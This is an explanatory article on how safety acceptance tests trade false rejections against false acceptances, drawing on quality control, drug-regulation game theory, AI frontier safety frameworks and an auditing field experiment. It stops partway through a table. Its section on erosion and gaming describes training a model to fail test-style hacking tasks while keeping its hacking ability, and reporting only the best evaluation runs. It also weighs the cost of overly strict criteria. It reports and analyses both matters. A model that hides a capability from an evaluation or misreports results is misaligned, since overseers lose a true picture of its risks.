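# The costs of safety criteria built to favor false rejections

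## How a test comes to reject good systems on purpose

An acceptance test determines whether people may use, sell or go on developing a product or system. Factories apply such tests to batches of parts, drug regulators to new medicines, and developers of the most capable AI models to each model before release. Any such test can produce a false acceptance, which lets through an unsafe system, or a false rejection, which turns away, delays or restricts a system that was safe enough.

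Some people who set tests would rather reject many good systems than accept one dangerous one. They therefore choose a rejection-biased criterion, which deliberately makes false rejections more common than false acceptances. This choice can be sensible, but it also has downsides, and whoever bears them has a reason to want the criterion changed.

### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

Quality control has older names for the two mistakes, producer's risk and consumer's risk, each named for the party it harms. The producer suffers when a test rejects a batch of acceptable quality, and the consumer suffers when it accepts a bad one, according to *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a handbook entry from NIST, the US standards institute. *Harold F. Dodge*, a biographical page from the American Society for Quality, credits Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories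 with developing both concepts.

The original aim was to protect the customer with as little inspection as possible, not to favor rejection. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) fixed the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a batch at the customer's defect limit, at 10 percent, then looked for the sampling plan that needed the least inspection. For example, a factory might make batches of 1,000 pieces with 0.45 percent normally defective, for a customer whose limit is 3 percent. Checking 75 pieces and allowing no defects fails 28.7 percent of ordinary batches, while checking 170 and allowing two defects fails only 4.2 percent. Both plans carry the same 10 percent consumer's risk, but when rejected batches are inspected in full, the second requires checking an average of 205 pieces per batch instead of 340.

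When a batch fails in this scheme, inspectors check every remaining piece and replace the bad ones rather than discard the whole batch. A false rejection therefore adds some hours of inspection, which is about the least harm such a mistake can do.

### Four places to put the bias

The most obvious way to make a test favor false rejections is through its cut-off, the score or level of evidence at which it switches from accept to reject. An example protocol published in March 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows how ignorance lowers a cut-off. METR scored models by the length of task they could manage, measured in human working time. It had no mapping from scores to required precautions that it felt able to defend, so it offered only a "very conservative" bound: a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe.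 METR could not vouch for the safety of models scoring above an hour, but it did not claim they were dangerous.

A safety buffer is a margin that makes the test trigger before the level of real concern. METR's one-hour bound includes one, which allows for a further fourfold scale-up of the model. Measurement scientists call the same thing a guard band. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives the example of a machine that makes resistors, 90 percent of which meet the specification. The maker narrows the range of acceptable readings slightly at both ends. Out of 100 resistors, the test then accepts 83 good ones and one bad one, and rejects seven good ones and nine bad ones. About 99 percent of the resistors that customers get meet the specification, but so do 44 percent of those the maker throws out.

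A test can also reject good systems because of where it places the burden of proof. Traffic radars are never exact, so in another of OIML's examples the police want to be 99.9 percent sure before they issue a ticket. With a limit of 100 km/h, they act only on readings of 107 or more. That rule gives drivers the benefit of the doubt, whereas METR's protocol puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a developer's safety argument depends on being 95 percent confident that a model is below some danger threshold, the whole confidence interval has to lie below it. A model whose best estimate is comfortably low can still fail because the developer ran too few trials.

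Finally, the default determines what happens in the grey zone, where the evidence shows neither that risk is low nor that it is high. Under METR's protocol, a developer in the grey zone could repeat the tasks until the interval cleared the threshold, or treat the model as above the threshold. A developer that applies safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is using a precautionary trigger, and it pays for those safeguards whether or not the model needed them.

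None of the four makes the test any better at telling safe from unsafe. According to OIML, when the product and the instrument are fixed, lowering the risk of either false acceptance or false rejection raises the other. Lowering both requires better measurement. In one of OIML's examples, an instrument five times as precise cuts false acceptances from about 0.1 percent to 0.04 percent and false rejections from about 1.5 percent to 0.07 percent.

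### The same test applied to AI models

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The assessment found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. This is a serious defect here because outsiders can't tell how strongly a vague criterion favors false rejections over false acceptances, or whether that balance has changed.

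Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in nine companies' policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had two levels. A model reached "High" in biology if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical weapon, and OpenAI then required safeguards before release. At "Critical", where a model could for instance help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Automated tests had preset scores meant to indicate that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI also used "holistic judgment", which can push the decision either way. A group of company leaders reviewed the results and made a recommendation to top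 management. OpenAI treated any test result as a lower bound on what users might later get out of the model, which pushes toward rejection.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Safeguards Report in OpenAI's framework had a similar structure. It listed the ways severe harm could occur, matched safeguards to each, gave evidence of how well they worked and estimated the remaining risk. One claim might be that malicious users cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses their requests and resists attempts to trick it. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so even a perfectly safe system should fail if its case is weak.

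Declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold counts as a "reject" outcome, which is easy to get backwards because it sounds like praise for the model. A false rejection is then a safeguard, delay or halt imposed on a model that did not need it. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" add to the confusion. OIML uses "false positive" for a bad item that passes, while someone testing for danger would naturally use it for a harmless model that the test flags as dangerous.

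### How much bias is worth having

Suppose 100 systems, 80 safe and 20 unsafe, are tested and each given a danger score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the mean is 0 for safe systems and 2 for unsafe ones. The two groups overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. Rejecting every system that scores above 1 turns away about 12.7 safe systems and admits 3.2 unsafe ones, on average. Lowering the cut-off to 0 reduces the number of unsafe systems admitted to about 0.5 but raises the number of safe systems rejected to 40.

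Which is better depends on the losses. Write L_R for the loss from a false rejection, L_A for the loss from a false acceptance, and p for the probability that a system with a given score is unsafe. Rejecting it costs (1 − p) × L_R on average, and accepting it costs p × L_A. Rejection is the cheaper choice when

p > L_R / (L_R + L_A).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this rule and pointed out that, odd as it seems, it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

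In the example, the odds that a system with score x is unsafe are (20/80) × e^(2x − 2). At a score of 0 that comes to 0.034, or a probability of about 3.3 percent. The rule puts the cut-off exactly there when L_A is 1/0.034 times L_R, so a cut-off at 0 is optimal when a false acceptance costs about 30 times as much as a false rejection. Other cost ratios give other cut-offs:

| A false acceptance costs | Best cut-off | Safe systems rejected (of 80) | Unsafe systems accepted (of 20) | Share of rejections that are false |
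|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 1.69 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 23% |
| 4 times as much | 1 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 43% |
| 30 times as much | 0 | 40 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 1,000 times as much | −1.76 | 76.9 | 0.002 | 79% |

So a test can be wrong in two rejections out of three and still be set correctly. The price of extra safety also climbs steeply. Moving the cut-off from 1 to 0 turns away about ten more safe systems for each additional unsafe one it stops, and right at 0 the rate has risen to thirty for one. By the bottom row the test amounts to a ban with a few exceptions. (The arithmetic holds the 80 and the 20 fixed, although developers who expect to fail may stay away or change what they submit.)

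An organization can end up with a cut-off of 0 without anyone choosing it. Suppose real concern begins at a score of 1. One committee adds a safety buffer of half a point, which lowers the line to 0.5. Another requires 95 percent confidence that the true score is below that line. If the measurement has a standard error of 0.3, this requirement lowers the cut-off by another half point, to about 0. Each step looks modest, but together they commit the organization to treating a false acceptance as 30 times as bad as a false rejection, a ratio it may never have discussed.

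### Worley's argument for preferring false rejections

In AI safety, the case for a very high cost ratio often resembles an argument about research in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019). The paper concerns the alignment of artificial general intelligence, the problem of making an AI with abilities as broad as a person's serve human interests. Worley argues that most outcomes cluster around complete success or existential catastrophe, with little in between. Researchers who give up on an alignment scheme that would have worked lose some time, "a comparatively small loss", while those who trust a scheme that fails lose nearly everything. He concludes that, all else equal, researchers should prefer false negatives (his term for false rejections) to false positives. In terms of the rule above, L_A is so large that even a tiny p calls for rejection.

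Rejecting a safe system is a small loss only if nothing else is used in the meantime. But something else may take its place, such as a rival's model, an older and worse system, or a scheme that nobody examined as closely. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, H the harm from an unsafe system, D the loss from delay, and r the probability that the replacement does the same harm, then the expected loss is p × H from accepting the system and D + r × H from rejecting it. Rejection is better only when p is greater than r + D/H. As H grows, D/H shrinks toward zero, which is Worley's point, but r does not shrink. If the replacement is a random, untested system from the same hundred, r is 20 percent. The cut-off should then never go below 1, however large H is, because a system scoring under 1 is less likely to do harm than its replacement.

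Worley assumes that somebody will eventually build AGI, which makes replacement more of a worry. But he is writing about which research to pursue. Dropping a line of research frees people to work on another and doesn't deploy anything, so his conclusion is safer there than it would be for a decision about releasing a model.

Worley's premise that outcomes are bimodal also matters. If a company can spot a bad release within days and withdraw it, the average false acceptance does much less harm than a catastrophe, so it outweighs a false rejection by less. OpenAI's framework dealt with this by tracking only capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and only where the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Something like Worley's premise is most plausible in those cases. Applying the same bias toward rejection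 to ordinary, reversible harms would need a separate argument.

Worley's second example shows how much the preference for false rejections depends on the condition "all else equal". He asks whether researchers should assume that an AGI will have a mind. Assuming that it will not carries the lower risk of false positives, because methods that work only on algorithms and behavior would still work if it did. He rejects that assumption anyway because he expects such methods to fail. They optimize for a measure of alignment, and the measure drifts away from actual alignment under optimization. His reasoning about minds is rather speculative, but one can doubt it and still accept the general lesson that a preference for false rejections can do little more than rank options with similar chances of success.

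### Why false rejections are hard to see

Setting L_R sensibly requires knowing how often false rejections happen and how much loss they cause, and usually nobody knows. An unsafe system that passes may cause an accident, with victims and a date on record, but the rejection letter for a safe system looks just like the letter for an unsafe one. Elkan similarly notes that when a bank turns down a loan applicant, its cash flow is the same whether that person would have repaid or defaulted.

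Dodge and Romig's inspectors avoided the problem because they then checked every piece in a failed batch, which showed how good the batch had been. OIML likewise says that determining afterward whether an item met its specification takes a second, much more accurate measurement. For AI models, there is often no such measurement. If a developer puts strict safeguards on a model and no disaster follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous. To find out which, the developer would have to remove the safeguards and see what happens, which the criterion forbids.

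The developer sees its own losses, in missed sales and in customers who leave for a competitor. But its complaints are weak evidence that a rejection was false, since it has the same reason to complain about a correct one. Most of the people who would have benefited from the rejected system never learn that it existed.

### Erosion, reinterpretation and gaming

With the cut-off at 0, a developer who protests that its rejected system was safe will be right two times out of three. The cut-off already allowed for these errors, so they are no argument against it, but they make every individual rejection easy to attack. Commercial pressure can then weaken a rejection-biased criterion in three ways. Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing any model that completes more than 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, unless the developer first adds costly safeguards. Its new model completes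 26 percent, and a rival launches next week.

Erosion loosens the criterion itself. The developer may publish a new version of its framework that changes the threshold from 20 percent to 30, or it may keep the threshold and grant exceptions to one model after another until exceptions are routine. An outsider can detect an amendment by comparing versions if the developer keeps the old ones public.

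Reinterpretation leaves the wording unchanged. The figure in the framework is still 20 percent, but the staff, who allowed retries last year, now count a task as completed only if the model succeeds on its first attempt. The score drops to 17 percent. Comparing versions of the framework won't reveal the change, so someone has to compare how the developer applied the same words to two models.

Gaming a safety criterion means changing the model, the test or the evidence without changing the criterion's wording or interpretation. For example, engineers could train the model to fail at tasks like those in the test. The model might then complete only 15 percent of the test tasks but still give the same help with hacking as before when a user phrases a request a little differently. Only a new test, with tasks the engineers have not seen, would show that it can still help.

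Erosion of a limit does not prove bad faith. If the old limit was too strict for the losses at stake, raising it is a correction. METR's protocol planned for revision. Once a model crossed a deliberately cautious threshold, the right response would often be to pause and build a better test before paying for expensive safeguards. METR also recognized that a company that had just failed the old test might "construct the new evals to produce the desired result".

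## What formal models predict when applicants and examiners respond

The 100-system example in the previous section assumed that companies would submit the same 80 safe and 20 unsafe systems whatever the cut-off. In practice, companies consider the test when deciding what to submit and how much evidence to pay for, and examiners know this. Economists and political scientists have modeled these reactions, mostly with drug regulation in mind. They reach different conclusions about strict tests, largely because their models make different assumptions about what the company knows and whether the examiner can keep a promise.

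### Reviewers in series and in parallel

The simplest model holds applicants' behavior fixed and varies how reviewers' decisions are combined. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares a hierarchy, in which a project needs every reviewer's approval, with a "polyarchy", in which one approval is enough. Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each passes 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones. The hierarchy then accepts 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of good projects and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of bad ones. The polyarchy rejects a project only if both reviewers turn it down, so it accepts 96 percent of good projects and 51 percent of bad ones.

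An organization can therefore end up with a criterion that favors rejection without making any single reviewer stricter. With 80 good and 20 bad projects, parallel review accepts about 26 more good projects and about 8 more bad ones than series review. Series review is better only if accepting a bad project does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers err independently. If both reviewers read the same test report and make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing, and either arrangement passes 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones. Reviewers may also take less care when they know that someone else will check, which the arithmetic ignores. Applicants can sometimes change the arrangement themselves. If a company can take a rejected project to another reviewer, the reviewers are in parallel,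 and with five reviewers available, 83 percent of bad projects are eventually approved.

### The deterrence argument for strict tests

A strict test can do something that no table of fixed numbers shows, which is to keep bad products from being submitted at all. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, modeled a company that knows whether its product is any good and a regulator that does not. To win approval, the company has to pay for a trial. A company with a bad product will take the gamble if

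chance of passing × profit from approval > cost of the trial.

The regulator can deter every company that knows its drug is ineffective by committing to a test whose false acceptance rate is no higher than the trial's cost divided by the profit from approval. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the rate can be at most 5 percent. Tetenov estimated that the ratio of cost to profit is around 15 percent for an average Phase III trial, the large late-stage trial that usually precedes a drug's approval.

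*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) uses a made-up example to show how a larger reward for approval can lead companies to test drugs that don't work. A trial costs $10 million, and it passes 80 percent of effective drugs and 5 percent of ineffective ones. If approval brings $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't run one, and every approved drug works. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs will then be ineffective. Cutting the false acceptance rate to 0.5 percent would make the company expect to lose money again.

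Bates and colleagues then applied the test to simplified versions of the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming trials that cost $50 million in total. The entries are what a company could expect to gain or lose by testing a placebo, in millions of dollars:

| Rule for approval | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
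| Two trials, both successful | 0.0625% | −49 | −44 | +13 |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −45 | 0 | +450 |
| Two trials, either successful | 4.94% | −1 | +444 | +4,900 |

The last rule is looser than the agency's usual practice. In a $1 billion market, it barely deters companies from testing drugs they know to be worthless, and in bigger markets it would make such tests very profitable.

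In the 100-system example, an unsafe system passes a cut-off of 1 about 16 percent of the time and a cut-off of 0 about 2.3 percent of the time. A developer who knows its system is unsafe will therefore pay for the test only if approval is worth more than about six times the test's cost at a cut-off of 1, or about 44 times at a cut-off of 0. When the value of approval is between those two multiples, only the stricter cut-off deters developers from submitting systems they know are unsafe.

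That gain is small if there are only 20 unsafe systems, since the strict test would have stopped nearly all of them anyway. But the number could grow, because companies could bring back some of what Bates and colleagues call the "seemingly infinite supply of abandoned drug candidates" if approval became easy enough. If the looser cut-off attracted 200 unsafe systems, it would accept about 32 of them, while the strict one would attract none. Moving the cut-off from 1 to 0 would still turn away 27 more safe systems, but it would keep out 32 unsafe ones. With a fixed pool, the same move turned away ten safe systems for each unsafe one it stopped, so an examiner who ignores deterrence can underestimate the value of strictness more than tenfold. Bates and colleagues raise this objection to a 2019 analysis by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, which called for false acceptance rates of up to 30 percent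 for some classes of drug without considering which new applicants such rates would attract.

Deterrence also makes a test's record look bad. If every developer with an unsafe system stays away, every system that the examiner rejects is safe. A critic could show that the test had rejected dozens of good products and never caught a bad one, but loosening the test would bring the bad ones back. The examiner may also be tempted to relax the test for each application, because anyone who applies probably has a good product. Tetenov's result therefore depends on a regulator that commits to applying the test even when it has good reason to believe the applicant.

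### When a strict test goes too far

The argument justifies only enough strictness to deter companies with ineffective drugs. In one of Bates and colleagues' examples, trial results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for ineffective drugs and 1 for effective ones, and approval is worth five times the cost of the trial. A false acceptance rate of 20 percent is then enough to deter these companies, and 56 percent of effective drugs pass. At the conventional 5 percent, only 26 percent pass, and the extra strictness keeps out no more ineffective drugs because the 20 percent rate already deters them. At 2 percent, even a company with an effective drug expects to recover only 73 percent of its costs, so it doesn't run the trial, and the drug is in effect falsely rejected without ever being reviewed.

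A regulator rarely knows what approval is worth to each company. In the model by Bates and colleagues, it doesn't need to, because the company chooses how its permitted profit will depend on the trial's result. The regulator requires only that a company with an ineffective drug not expect to earn more than it spent on the trial. If f(Z) is the permitted profit after result Z and C is the cost of the trial, the average of f(Z) must be at most C whenever the drug does not work. Dividing f(Z) by C gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect.

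Such contracts protect a regulator that does not know how many applicants are bluffing. Bates and colleagues prove that only these contracts give the best worst-case result. Given the full menu, a company that could earn at most R will choose an all-or-nothing test with a false acceptance rate of C/R. The test is therefore stricter for companies that could earn more, even though the regulator does not need to know R. However, this approach requires the power to limit profits, which the FDA does not have.

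Several features of real markets weaken the threat from bluffers. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that they left out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who won't pay much for a doubtful drug. They also assumed that the company knows whether its drug works, which it seldom does. A cautious company will avoid a gamble that only just pays on average, but caution also keeps away some companies with good products. Published cost estimates also vary, from a median of $20 million in direct costs for one trial to an average of $314 million for a drug's whole Phase III program, including what the money could have earned elsewhere. Bates and colleagues chose a low number because a bluffer would run small, cheap trials.

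Retries can undermine deterrence when they are cheap. If each attempt costs the full $50 million, a second attempt roughly doubles both the chance of passing and the cost, so an unprofitable gamble stays unprofitable. If retries are free, an applicant can test a bad product 20 times at no extra cost, and a 5 percent chance of passing each time becomes a 64 percent chance of passing at least once. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) likewise notes that a good threshold discourages fishing for a positive result only to the extent that collecting data costs money. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach a related conclusion about studies that test many hypotheses at once. The regulator needs no correction for multiple tests when costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, but should apply one when all costs are fixed.

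Deterrence of this kind is probably weaker for AI models than for drugs. By the time a developer tests a model, it has already paid for training, so it can avoid only the cost of the test. If the test cost $1 million and release were worth $1 billion, deterrence would require a false acceptance rate below 0.1 percent. A strict test might still affect which models developers train, if they can predict which will fail. But under a frontier safety framework the developer usually tests its own model, whereas in the theory, the applicant and examiner are separate parties.

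### Products just below the standard

In Tetenov's model, the regulator keeps out every bad product. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) reaches a less clear-cut result. In its model, the company is unsure how good its product is but knows more than the regulator, and the regulator decides on each application without committing to anything beforehand. The company can run up to two experiments, and everyone sees the results. After each one, it may submit the product or give up. Both sides want good products on the market, but the regulator has the higher standard.

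In one numerical example that fits the model, quality runs from 0 to 1 and the regulator wants at least 0.36. A fifth of companies have promising products with an expected quality of 0.33, and the rest have weak ones at 0.17. A successful experiment raises those estimates to 0.43 and 0.29. The regulator would like to approve the promising products at that point and make the weak ones wait, but it cannot tell them apart. If it approved every product with one success, companies with weak products would also apply as soon as they had one success.

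When an application costs 0.2 and an experiment 0.005, the model has an equilibrium in which the regulator rejects 14 percent of these applications at random, just enough to leave a weak company indifferent between applying now and running another experiment. About 48 percent of the applications still come from weak companies. The regulator therefore makes both kinds of mistake, and the products it approves at this stage have an average quality of exactly 0.36, the regulator's minimum. According to Carpenter and Ting, a regulator can deter the worst products but cannot screen out those just below the standard.

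Raising the standard in this model reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections, as it did with a fixed pool. Raising the cost of applying can make the regulator more lenient. If an application costs 0.22 instead of 0.2, weak companies have less reason to apply, so the regulator trusts applicants more and rejects only 9 percent. False rejections fall, but a larger share of the weak products submitted is approved.

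Carpenter and Ting compared some of these predictions with FDA records. Of 16,723 drugs with reliable data on their clinical development, companies had submitted only 2,789 to the agency, so most of the selection happened before any regulator made a decision. Much of it presumably had nothing to do with the regulator, since many drugs fail in trials. Among 1,071 approved drugs, 6.1 percent were later withdrawn in at least one other highly developed country, which they treated as a sign of a false acceptance. For large companies whose drugs had long development times, more experience was associated with fewer such withdrawals, as the model predicted. The model predicted the opposite pattern for short development times, but the evidence for it was mixed.

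The study did not test the predictions about false rejections, because nearly every drug approved abroad eventually won approval in the United States, and nobody could identify the drugs that regulators everywhere had wrongly rejected. The data therefore bear on the half of the model that matters less for judging the harm strict criteria do.

### Examiners who do not pay for the evidence

An examiner who can keep asking for more studies will ask for too many. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company and an examiner who both watch a running estimate of the probability that a product is good. The company pays for the research and profits from approval whether or not the product is good. The examiner gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The examiner approves if the estimate rises to an upper standard, and the company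 gives up if it falls to a lower one.

Henry and Ottaviani compared three ways to divide control between the company and the examiner. In the first, the company may ask for approval only once, and the examiner must accept or reject the request. The company stops its research as soon as the evidence is just enough for the examiner to approve. This threshold follows the rule from the previous section. If a false acceptance is 30 times as bad as a false rejection, the examiner approves once the probability that the product is safe reaches 96.8 percent.

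In the second, the examiner can withhold approval and wait for more evidence. Delay is the only downside for the examiner, so it demands more than 96.8 percent. The company must then meet a higher threshold, so it abandons research earlier when results disappoint. The examiner's caution therefore causes false rejections that look like the company's own decisions.

In the third, the examiner announces a standard in advance and keeps to it. The examiner does best by promising a more lenient standard than it would apply without a promise. Lowering the standard slightly does the examiner almost no harm, because the standard was already near the level it prefers, and the company keeps researching for longer in return. Both sides gain, even though the examiner gives no weight to the company's profits.

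Commitment favors strictness in Tetenov's model and leniency in Henry and Ottaviani's because the company knows different things in each. Tetenov's company knows whether its product is good and might apply even if it isn't, so the regulator needs to deter it. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, nobody knows at the start whether the product is good, and the main danger is that the company stops doing research. A developer that has privately discovered a dangerous ability in its model is like Tetenov's company. A developer that has just finished training and doesn't know what its model can do is closer to Henry and Ottaviani's, and an examiner that treats it as if it were hiding something may get less research.

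Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, the more lenient first arrangement, with its single request, gives higher total welfare than a standard the examiner has committed to. If research and delay cost nothing, the committed standard is best. Total welfare here means the company's payoff plus the examiner's, so if a bad product could kill people who never used it, their losses count only if the examiner's payoff includes them. Few examiners of AI models have been given such a payoff.

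The model also assumes that everyone sees the research results. Its conclusions still hold if only the company sees the results, as long as the company can prove what it discloses and the examiner knows how long the research lasted. A developer that runs an evaluation ten times and reports only the best three runs breaks the second condition.

Henry and Ottaviani also describe a result by McClellan (2017) that bears on erosion. If the examiner may announce a standard that changes with the evidence, the best plan is to start with a high standard and lower it when the results turn bad and the applicant is about to quit. The standard never drops below the point where approval does more harm than good on average. To an outsider, this looks the same as giving in to a struggling applicant. But the examiner set the schedule and its floor before seeing any results, and an outsider can check that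 only if the examiner wrote them down.

### Pressure from the error people can see

In these models the examiner's values stay the same, but public agencies answer to politicians and voters, who react mainly to the mistakes they have seen. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) used the theory of redundant checks to examine how far NASA's organization contributed to the loss of the space shuttle, and a 1997 book extended the approach to the FDA. He describes a kind of cycle in which overseers want no more false acceptances after a disaster, so the agency adds checks in series. After years without an accident, the complaints are about delays and cost, and the agency removes checks to reduce them until another false acceptance occurs.

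The example of two reviewers from the start of this section shows why removing one can seem harmless. Suppose one launch in 100 would be unsafe, and any unsafe launch that goes ahead ends in an accident. With two reviewers in series, the chance of an accident is 0.09 percent per launch. Dropping one reviewer more than triples it, to 0.3 percent, but the agency still has an 86 percent chance of completing 50 launches without an accident, compared with 96 percent before. The share of safe launches that it wrongly stops falls at once from 36 percent to 20 percent. A manager would notice within months that fewer safe launches were being stopped, but could easily retire before an accident happened.

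Heimann's account is hard to test because it rests on two agencies whose budgets, technology and leaders changed along with their political incentives, and those changes might also explain the events. It also gives little guidance on when the swing should stop. Removing a check after a long safe period is a mistake only if the check did more good than harm, and the safe period by itself is weak evidence of whether it did.

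### Races that lower safety effort

Competition can lead developers to reduce safety even when there is no examiner. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

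In a model of two competing teams, each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither knows its own skill or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, which balances the risk of losing against the risk of winning with an unsafe system. If both know all the skill levels, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in skill, because with any more the other team could overtake it by cutting safety further. The average lead is one third, so the winner's average safety level drops from 0.5 to 0.33. With five teams, it drops from 0.2 to 0.17.

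Teams choose less safety when they have more rivals and, to the surprise of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when they know more about those rivals. The teams' choice also depends on how hostile they are to each other. If two uninformed teams mind a rival's win only half as much as a disaster, both choose full safety.

A strict test that applied to every team would prevent this decline, since no team could gain by skimping on safety. A test that binds only one team mostly makes that team lose, so a less careful rival's system arrives first. Some AI developers address this with competitor clauses, which let them relax their criteria if a rival proceeds without equivalent safeguards.

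Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume a single race with one winner and a fixed trade-off between speed and safety. Companies that release a new AI model every few months compete repeatedly, so an accident can make them lose later rounds, and careful work sometimes improves their products. The race model shows how competition could reduce safety effort, but its numbers are not estimates of the size of that reduction.

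### When rejections do not stand

All the models with an examiner assume that a rejection is final, but a company can often get one reversed by appeal, political pressure or an exemption from its own management. The following arithmetic is this reference's own illustration. It returns to the 100 systems, keeps the pool fixed, and assumes that some share of the strict test's rejections is overturned regardless of whether the system is safe.

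At a cut-off of 0, the test accepts 0.46 unsafe systems on average and rejects 19.54. If a share f of the rejections is overturned, the number of unsafe systems that get through is 0.46 + 19.54f. A cut-off of 1 that everyone honors lets through 3.17. The strict test becomes the more dangerous of the two when

f > (3.17 − 0.46) / 19.54 ≈ 14 percent.

| Criterion | Unsafe systems that get through (of 20) | Safe systems kept out (of 80) |
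|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 1, all rejections stand | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| Cut-off at 0, all rejections stand | 0.5 | 40 |
| Cut-off at 0, 14% overturned at random | 3.2 | 34.4 |
| Cut-off at 0, 30% overturned at random | 6.3 | 28 |

At 14 percent, the strict test offers no more protection than the looser one, because random reversals release systems with terrible scores as readily as those that narrowly fail. The strict test still keeps out almost three times as many safe systems.

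The result changes when reversals depend on how safe a system is. If appeals succeed only for systems that scored between 0 and 1, the outcome is the same as enforcing a cut-off at 1. If safe systems are three times as likely as unsafe ones to win an appeal, about a third of all rejections can be overturned before the strict test lets through more unsafe systems than the looser one. But unsafe systems could also be the more likely winners, because more capable models may be both more dangerous and more profitable, which would give their developers more reason to contest a rejection. If unsafe systems are twice as likely to win, the share of rejections that can be overturned falls to about 9 percent.

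The comparison also assumes that none of the looser test's rejections are overturned. If the same share of each test's rejections is overturned, the strict test always lets through fewer unsafe systems. If 10 percent of the looser test's rejections are overturned, the strict test lets through more unsafe systems only when more than 22 percent of its own are. There is some reason to expect a higher share for the strict test, since it rejects about 60 systems instead of 30 and two thirds of its rejections are false, compared with 43 percent. Whether the difference is large enough is an empirical question.

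Overturning even a small share of rejections weakens deterrence. At a cut-off of 0, a developer with an unsafe system has a 2.3 percent chance of approval, so it would apply only if approval were worth 44 times the cost of the test. If 5 percent of rejections are overturned at random, that chance rises to 7.2 percent, and approval has to be worth only 14 times the cost of the test.

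## Field experiments and market data on inspectors under competition

In many markets the tested party chooses and pays the tester. A company that can choose a tester who won't reject its product has no need to appeal a rejection. Researchers have looked for the effect on results by checking testers' reports against independent measurements, following up on products that passed, and comparing testers who have many rivals with testers who have few.

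### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state's pollution board. As safeguards, the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings.

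In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants that still chose their own auditors.

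Those checks showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported that 93 percent of the plants were within the limit, including 73 percent that were between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found 59 percent of plants over the limit and only 19 percent in that range.

The auditors' readings bunched below the limit but the engineers' did not, so the bunching can't be explained by plants cleaning up just enough to comply. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, perhaps because auditors found it cheaper to write down a plausible figure than to measure. The reports therefore hid violations and were also a poor guide to how dirty any particular plant was.

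The regression estimates for all pollutants together imply roughly these rates:

| Share of readings over the legal limit | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Reported by the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |

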